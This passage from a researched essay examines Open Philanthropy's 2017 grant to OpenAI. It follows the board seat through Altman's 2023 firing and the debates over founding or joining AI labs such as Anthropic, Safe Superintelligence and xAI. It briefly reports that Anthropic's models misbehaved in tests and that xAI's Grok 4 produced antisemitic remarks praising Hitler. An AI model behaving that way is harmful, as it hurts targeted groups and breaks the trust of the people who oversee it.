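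Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who defended the grant years later, still thought its main harm could be encouraging people to work at OpenAI. He guessed that staff who had joined out of concern for the long-term future had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by six months to three years, which he considered far more important than anything the $30 million bought. He acknowledged that his estimate was higher than most people's and that the grant was not responsible for most of those careers. He also thought these people's presence at OpenAI was probably good on balance, because of their influence and safety work. If he is even roughly right about the speed-up, Hoffman was correct to care more about people joining OpenAI than about the money.

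### Would prosaic alignment solve the right problem?

Whether OpenAI took talent away from alignment depends on what counts as alignment. In the comments, Christiano argued that people should work on prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with machine learning methods like those already known. He said Hoffman hadn't engaged with this argument, and Hoffman acknowledged owing him a reply. Christiano did agree that OpenAI was not yet investing much in alignment of any kind.

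Sarah Constantin thought prosaic alignment was a much easier problem than the one Yudkowsky had posed. Christiano could make assumptions about how a known kind of machine learns and build safeguards into its training. Yudkowsky wanted guarantees that would hold for an AI of any power, even one rewriting its own code, and Constantin expected this to require new fields of mathematics or computer science. She saw nothing wrong with starting on the easier problem. But OpenAI was the field's most visible institution, and she feared the grant would convince technical people that there was no harder problem to solve. They had a motive to believe it, because they could then work on safety without leaving well-paid careers in machine learning.

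Christiano corrected her account of the disagreement. As he understood it, MIRI thought his approach was impossible, while he gave it about an even chance of working. He thought researchers should try the easy approaches thoroughly before asking everyone to back "a crazy hard approach". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought Christiano's approach was far easier than MIRI's but would probably fail. He doubted that such methods could reliably control even humans while leaving them useful.

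Hoffman argued that institutions should be easier to align than an advanced AI because they consist of human beings, who are slower and easier to understand. If nobody can align an institution, he wrote, then asking one to build a safe AI is like instructing an unsafe weak AI to make a safe strong one. This argument applies to any developer, including one run by MIRI.

Hoffman also argued that if prosaic methods were enough, AI safety would be part of capabilities research and wouldn't need its own name. Christiano asked why that should be true. It doesn't follow, because a company can make a system more powerful without finding out whether it pursues the intended goals, and may have commercial reasons to do so. Christiano was also right that people would have to align machine learning systems, since today's most capable AIs are built that way. It is still unknown whether methods like his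 will work on a superintelligence, which was the case Constantin and Hoffman cared about.

### Friends and housemates

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates for a partnership, but it did not say which advisers. In August 2017 it stopped publishing such disclosures by default, citing the privacy of staff and grantees.

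In a comment on Hoffman's essay, Constantin wrote, "From the outside, this looks like nepotism." She contrasted the grant with giving the money to Stuart Russell, a leading academic in AI safety, though Open Philanthropy had already funded his group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Constantin didn't object to finding a candidate through friends, but wanted an impersonal test to decide, much as an employer might interview a friend without promising a job. Open Philanthropy had published no comparison of the organisations working on AI safety. She also warned that a donor who pays for influence can't easily show the public what it achieved, because the influence happens in private.

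Elizabeth replied that the other big players were companies or governments and couldn't take donations, and that Open Philanthropy's grants were meant to change things, not to reward the winner of a fair contest. Hoffman said he agreed with parts of both views. The personal ties alone would not have troubled him, because the much smaller MIRI grant involved just as many. He was more worried about the idea of buying influence by making large grants to whichever organisation was already the richest.

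In 2017 OpenAI had less money than Hoffman thought, so a donor providing a third of a year's spending could have had leverage. Any leverage didn't last, because in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times the whole grant.

### What happened to the seat

Karnofsky served on the board from 2017 to 2021. He left because of a conflict of interest after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded the rival laboratory Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the same year, and the 2021 tax filing lists them both. Observers have generally treated Toner as Karnofsky's successor, but Open Philanthropy's account of the grant doesn't mention a right to name one.

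Very little is known about what Karnofsky accomplished. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but was unsure what else he could legally share. Another forum user remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, saying that the board seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. This account is second-hand and outsiders can't check it, so Constantin was right to warn about closed doors.

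Karnofsky defended the decision in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place, and that helping with its governance early on had been valuable in itself. Later that year OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had already secured on aligning superintelligence, and one supporter said the grant had now paid off. Both leaders of the team responsible left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

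The seat also gave its holder limited information about the company. Toner later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman. Four of its six members voted for the dismissal: Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Sutskever. The other two were Altman and Brockman. If an ally of Altman had sat in Toner's place, the vote would have been three to three, so the seat that began with Open Philanthropy's grant may well have decided the outcome.

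The decision lasted five days. Altman returned after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, gives a persuasive explanation. OpenAI had designed its structure to protect the board from shareholders, who usually push a company towards profit. But it had also given its employees a share of future profits, and it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders", who had no vote on the nonprofit's board but could make the company worthless by withdrawing. Open Philanthropy had obtained a seat on a board whose most important decision the employees and Microsoft could reverse.

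Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The replacements came mostly from government and the technology industry, although Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, joined in 2024. In Musk's lawsuit, his lawyers used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Piedmont Exedra reported that three witnesses, including a director who had voted to fire Altman, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

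In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It also holds about $130 billion in assets, mostly OpenAI stock, making it the largest nonprofit in the United States. Other charities questioned the foundation's independence from the company in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Musk's lawyer told the jury that the foundation was only nominally in charge and had hired its first employees a month before the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer mocked the idea that Musk's old donations came with permanent conditions, and Open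 Philanthropy's influence hadn't lasted either.

### Was it a foreseeable mistake?

In 2024 Stephen Fowler argued on LessWrong that the grant had been a predictably bad decision. He wrote that OpenAI was putting capabilities ahead of safety, as anyone should have expected from people offered enormous profits and power. He wanted outsiders to re-examine the other major decisions of everyone involved, including Karnofsky and Christiano. Some readers thought this was scapegoating and would make it harder to learn what had gone wrong.

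Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that Open Philanthropy hadn't made the grant to speed OpenAI up, so showing that OpenAI was harmful did not show that the grant was. Fowler then said that the board had failed to remove Altman, and that the association with Open Philanthropy had let OpenAI look safer than it was and had led people to take jobs there. He added that the money had probably increased OpenAI's research output. Shlegeris concentrated on the first of these harms. He said that when the board fired Altman, prediction markets gave a real chance that Altman would stay out, and that if he had, Fowler would hardly have called the seat's influence underwhelming. Fowler said this shifted his view slightly.

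Shlegeris was right that a failed attempt doesn't prove the plan was foolish. But his reply doesn't address the other harms, and Open Philanthropy had written that funding OpenAI would probably be good even without the partnership. Another reader still thought $30 million was a reasonable price for a seat at what became the leading laboratory, and that the real mistake was giving up the seat without trying to keep it.

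One participant proposed testing whether the mistake was foreseeable by looking for people who had called it one at the time. Hoffman had done so within weeks of the grant. He predicted that newcomers would take the grant as an endorsement of OpenAI, which was one of Fowler's complaints seven years later. He did not predict that OpenAI's employees and Microsoft would overrule its board.

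## How has the argument been used in deciding whether to found or join a lab for safety's sake?

Few people who later argued about AI labs cited Hoffman. LessWrong automatically lists links to a post from its own pages and the Effective Altruism Forum. It lists four posts and two comments that link to Hoffman's essay, the latest from March 2024. The list for a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton, who was then working at OpenAI, has 17 entries, though some are duplicates. Hoffman does not appear to have published anything more about the essay.

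### The posts that link to it

A researcher at the Foundational Research Institute wrote the earliest of the four, *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* (2018). The post suggests that governments use tools such as liability and antitrust law to reward today's machine learning companies for cooperating. Whoever builds AGI might then inherit the habit of cooperating, much as companies made to pay for workplace accidents develop a safety culture that can outlast the rule. The researcher adds that cooperation may make AI safer while openness may make it less safe, and probably links to Hoffman to support the second claim. But the researcher suspects that cooperation is hard without some openness, a difficulty Hoffman didn't consider.

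In August 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI's work was unintentionally increasing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). The user had found Hoffman's essay but thought the situation had probably changed since. One person replied that Hoffman and Scott Alexander had already created a good discussion when OpenAI launched, although Hoffman wrote his essay sixteen months after the launch.

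*How to think about and deal with OpenAI* (2021) started from a tweet by Yudkowsky and asked whether people should debate such things in public. One commenter feared a culture war that would have no effect on OpenAI. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years wanted the public debate, even though the subject had made them anxious "countless times".

In *What should the EA/AI safety community change*, Siebe (2024) asked what to do now that Altman had shown his priorities. Ben West argued in a comment that doubts about OpenAI were old, quoting Hoffman's report that nobody in the AI risk community would defend OpenAI "as conceived". He thought people who joined OpenAI had known that its priorities differed from theirs and had still expected to do some good there.

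West was answering a user called Jason, who replied that the early critics had believed OpenAI when it said it would be open. Jason thought OpenAI had become more dangerous by giving up that mission, because an organisation devoted to publishing its research was unlikely to raise the enormous sums needed to reach the frontier. This complicates Hoffman's view that openness made the race worse, because if Jason is right, openness also limited how fast OpenAI itself could advance.

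None of these four authors used Hoffman's essay to decide whether anyone should start a lab, but the 2020 question led to the most careful account of why his claim is hard to test.

### More dangerous than what?

Vaniver, a LessWrong user who had once worked at MIRI, answered that a claim about "increasing" risk needs a counterfactual baseline, and that it wasn't obvious which one to pick. For MIRI, for example, the answer may differ depending on whether we compare the real world with one in which its employees vanish, one in which it collapses and they find other jobs, one in which another organisation absorbs it, or one in which it has a little more money.

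Vaniver cited Hoffman's essay as an example of discussing the matter in public, and saw several obstacles to doing this well. People who think OpenAI is dangerous may say whatever is most likely to change its behaviour, rather than whatever would settle the question fastest. Those who know the most are close to OpenAI and have reasons to be careful. It is also much harder to name three researchers who are making the world more dangerous than three who are making it safer.

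Indirect effects are also hard to predict. Vaniver imagined a case in which Hoffman's story of the founding was true, OpenAI would succeed in building beneficial AI, and DeepMind would have failed. DeepMind's direct effect would then be harmful, but its total effect would be good, because nobody would have founded OpenAI without it. Judging an organisation as a whole also misses differences within it. Vaniver thought that wide access to AI was probably harmful, but that OpenAI had already moved from that aim towards sharing the benefits.

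A rough calculation shows how much the baseline matters. In 2022 Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers. The calculation assumes, purely for illustration, that one alignment researcher's work cancels out the harm done by one capabilities researcher.

| What the staff would do if OpenAI didn't exist | Capabilities researchers OpenAI adds | Alignment researchers OpenAI adds | Net effect |
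|---|---|---|---|
| None would work on AI | 100 | 30 | −70 |
| 90 capabilities and 10 alignment researchers would do the same work elsewhere | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| 90 capabilities and 25 alignment researchers would do the same work elsewhere | 10 | 5 | −5 |

OpenAI does the same things in every row, yet the verdict changes twice. People have disagreed about the difference between the last two rows. One person in the 2020 discussion thought OpenAI gave Christiano and Chris Olah, another safety researcher, better support than they would have had elsewhere. A commenter in 2021 thought OpenAI's safety researchers could probably have worked at DeepMind, so OpenAI deserved no credit for employing them.

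The calculation leaves out OpenAI's effect on its rivals. Hoffman stated a baseline for that effect, but in 2017 commenters attacked the baseline more effectively than any other part of his argument.

### Yudkowsky's verdict and three concrete harms

Yudkowsky's tweet was much harsher than anything Hoffman wrote and didn't cite him. He said the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by destroying a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI, and that nothing else its founders had done in their lives mattered by comparison. Several readers of *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* asked what cooperation he meant, and one doubted that it would have survived the next six years.

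A commenter there made three criticisms that are easier to check. The first was that OpenAI had spread the belief that researchers should make their work available to everyone, which would put pressure on laboratories to publish even when the stakes were high. The second was that OpenAI had given the world two leading AGI laboratories, which are harder to coordinate than one. The third was that it had attracted competitors and investment by publishing the methods behind GPT and its scaling laws, which describe how AI improves predictably with more computing power and data. The commenter conceded that other laboratories would probably have appeared eventually and that someone else would have found the scaling laws, but thought OpenAI had made both happen sooner.

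Another reader suggested that DeepMind, with its greater resources, might have built something like GPT-3 first. If making such a model larger is enough to produce AGI, the world would then have had less time between seeing what AGI would look like and having it. Someone else defended publication by comparing it to nuclear treaties, which depend on each side being able to check on the other. Laboratories that share results now could learn to trust each other before the stakes rise. The first commenter answered that leading laboratories can share information privately, while publishing it also helps everyone else. I think that is right about the final stages of a race, but it doesn't explain how laboratories with no history of sharing would come to trust each other.

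Others spread the blame more widely. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, said in 2021 that the physicist Michael Nielsen believed effective altruists' worries about AI had helped bring about both DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't endorse the idea, but he hadn't seen the movement grapple with it. After ChatGPT, a reader replying to Akash in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that the AI safety community "has created the AGI race", citing a Peking University professor who had just told a Communist Party conference that China should go all in to reach AGI before the United States. The speech shows that people in China had noticed ChatGPT, but not that China would have held back without it.

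### Two defences of OpenAI

Hilton wrote *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) while working there, and Altman reviewed a draft. Hilton said OpenAI's leaders cared about existential risk and disagreed with their critics mostly over facts. He said the leaders thought a slow takeoff more likely than their critics did, were more optimistic about solving alignment, and worried more about bad actors building AGI. He considered OpenAI a great place to work on reducing existential risk.

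Hilton also conceded that most of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities and that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk. He thought GPT-3 had created "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around language models, which supports the commenter's point about attracting rivals. If forced to choose, he would probably have slowed OpenAI's capabilities work. A critic of his post complained that almost nobody held three of the five misconceptions he corrected, so he only seemed to answer OpenAI's critics.

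In March 2026 Hilton added a note saying that he no longer held many of these opinions. He warned that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". His change of mind weakens the defence considerably, since its main value was that it came from an insider.

Andrew Critch, who has spent his career trying to reduce existential risk, defended OpenAI on different grounds in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He thought OpenAI had reduced the risk overall, mainly by releasing products that were useful but visibly fallible, so that the public could discuss AI in concrete terms. He still gave humanity about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and wanted governments to stop Microsoft from training large models at all.

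Critch also argued that OpenAI attracted too much criticism because it said and released more than other labs, and that those labs would learn from this to say less. That is a fair warning to anyone using Hoffman's argument against a single company. Critch liked OpenAI's Charter because it let employees and the public put pressure on the company, but six months later the employees used their power to bring Altman back. Critch's main claim is harder to judge, because ChatGPT increased both public concern about AI and commercial competition.

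### Anthropic

Anthropic is the clearest test of whether people accepted Hoffman's argument. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, founded it in 2021 because they wanted a lab more focused on safety. If Hoffman is right that adding a well-intentioned competitor makes everyone less safe, the founders repeated OpenAI's mistake.

Anthropic answers that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. It also argues that researchers need the most capable models to study the dangers those models pose, and that a leading company can influence regulation and its rivals' practices. The first argument is close to what Altman told Musk before they founded OpenAI.

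There is some evidence that being founded for safety affected how Anthropic behaved. It had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research rather than releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. So Anthropic declined to start the chatbot race, but joined after it had begun.

It is less clear how much safety work Anthropic added. Hilton reported that most of OpenAI's interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, stopped after Olah left. Some of Anthropic's interpretability work therefore replaced work that might have continued at OpenAI. But Hilton also wrote that none of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team at the time of the split had moved to Anthropic, and that four were still at OpenAI.

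In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "inevitable". He writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws. They did much of this work at OpenAI, so the people behind one of the harms attributed to OpenAI in 2021 later founded Anthropic, its safety-minded rival. Amodei says that AI writes much of Anthropic's code and is substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models. He thinks that within a year or two, one generation might build the next by itself. He considers misalignment a real risk and reports that Anthropic's models have misbehaved in tests, but he rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable.

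Critics doubt that good intentions can survive this kind of competition. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had commented on Hilton's draft, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. In posts that Fortune (2025) reported, he called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and argued that even if one laboratory wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. Hoffman had made almost exactly the same argument, though Adler didn't cite him.

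In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors went ahead. He may be right, but the decision gives the critics a good example of the pressure Hoffman described affecting a lab whose founders had left OpenAI over safety.

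Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 shows who would make such decisions in future. Fortune reported that month that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and that its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

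Public shareholders will therefore have almost no control. But OpenAI's board was defeated in 2023 by pressure other than shareholders' votes. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and its suppliers of computing power could withdraw. The structure also relies on the founders' judgement. In the 2024 discussion that cited Hoffman, Jason warned against any plan that needs a small, closely connected group to resist money, power and fame.

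### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company said it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. This plan avoids some of the harms on the 2021 list, because a lab that sells and publishes very little gives competitors little to copy. It doesn't avoid the basic problem, because the company also said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and a rival that can't see its progress may assume it is far ahead.

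Improve the News' *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever launches rival AI startup* (2024) gave the opposing view that OpenAI was better placed to make AI safe because it had learned from selling products to the public. Hilton had also written that OpenAI released models partly to learn about safety. Safe Superintelligence gave up that source of information in exchange for less pressure to release products.

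Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year he signed the letter calling for a pause. According to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google* (2026), he told the court he got the idea for OpenAI after Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over AI. By 2023 he distrusted OpenAI as well.

xAI's record does little for the idea that a founder who fears AI will build it more carefully. When it released its Grok 4 model in 2025, the system produced antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Marcus, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* (2025), noted that most other major language models don't share these tendencies and found it disturbing that xAI couldn't get basic things right. Offensive text is a long way from a superintelligence that kills everyone, but a company that struggles with the first is unlikely to be ready for the second.

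Hoffman argues that distrust makes AI teams race, and distrust has also led people to found new teams. Musk started OpenAI because he distrusted Google, and people who came to distrust OpenAI then started Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and xAI.

### Taking a job at a laboratory

Someone who thinks it was wrong to found OpenAI can still reasonably work there, because OpenAI already exists and will probably hire somebody else if they refuse. The effect of joining depends on how the applicant differs from the next candidate and what the applicant would otherwise do.

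Vaniver thought people who took safety seriously should consider joining a lab, especially a team that worked on reducing existential risk. Vaniver argued that many machine learning researchers pick up their political opinions from the people they have lunch with, so careful colleagues might change attitudes at a lab toward releasing its models. Jason expected the lab to influence the newcomers instead, and quoted the Bible: "Bad company corrupts good character." A reader of Hoffman's essay had asked about influencing OpenAI from inside, and someone had replied that this could work only if everyone knew that no credible person thought OpenAI's original mandate promoted long-run safety.

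In 2024, a LessWrong user called on 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, to remove OpenAI from its job board. The user said that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless, and that two waves of alignment researchers had already left. The user thought a few people with the right skills and a clear plan might still do some good there, but that a public job board was a poor way to find them.

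The head of 80,000 Hours' job board agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and no longer trusted it to prioritise existential safety. But the board was meant to help people find useful work, not to endorse employers. 80,000 Hours had recently cut its OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work, which it still considered worth filling. A critic answered that the listings looked like endorsements whatever 80,000 Hours intended. Another asked whether it would advertise for an environmental manager at BP, who might reduce pollution while helping the oil company improve its reputation.

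The critics had a stronger case against the board's earlier policy. As recently as February 2024, an 80,000 Hours writer said that working at a leading lab, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. Someone who takes a capabilities job to gain experience speeds up the work Hoffman worried about, and the benefit depends on what they do years later. *A tale of two Sams* (2024) asked whether the movement should keep sending talented young people into AI companies when so many left frustrated and disillusioned.

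Applicants also had trouble finding out what they were joining. A researcher who left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 said that former insiders with a bad impression felt constrained in what they could say, and often had a conflict of interest because they worked for a competitor. OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, so applicants could infer very little from the first wave of alignment researchers' silence about why they had left.
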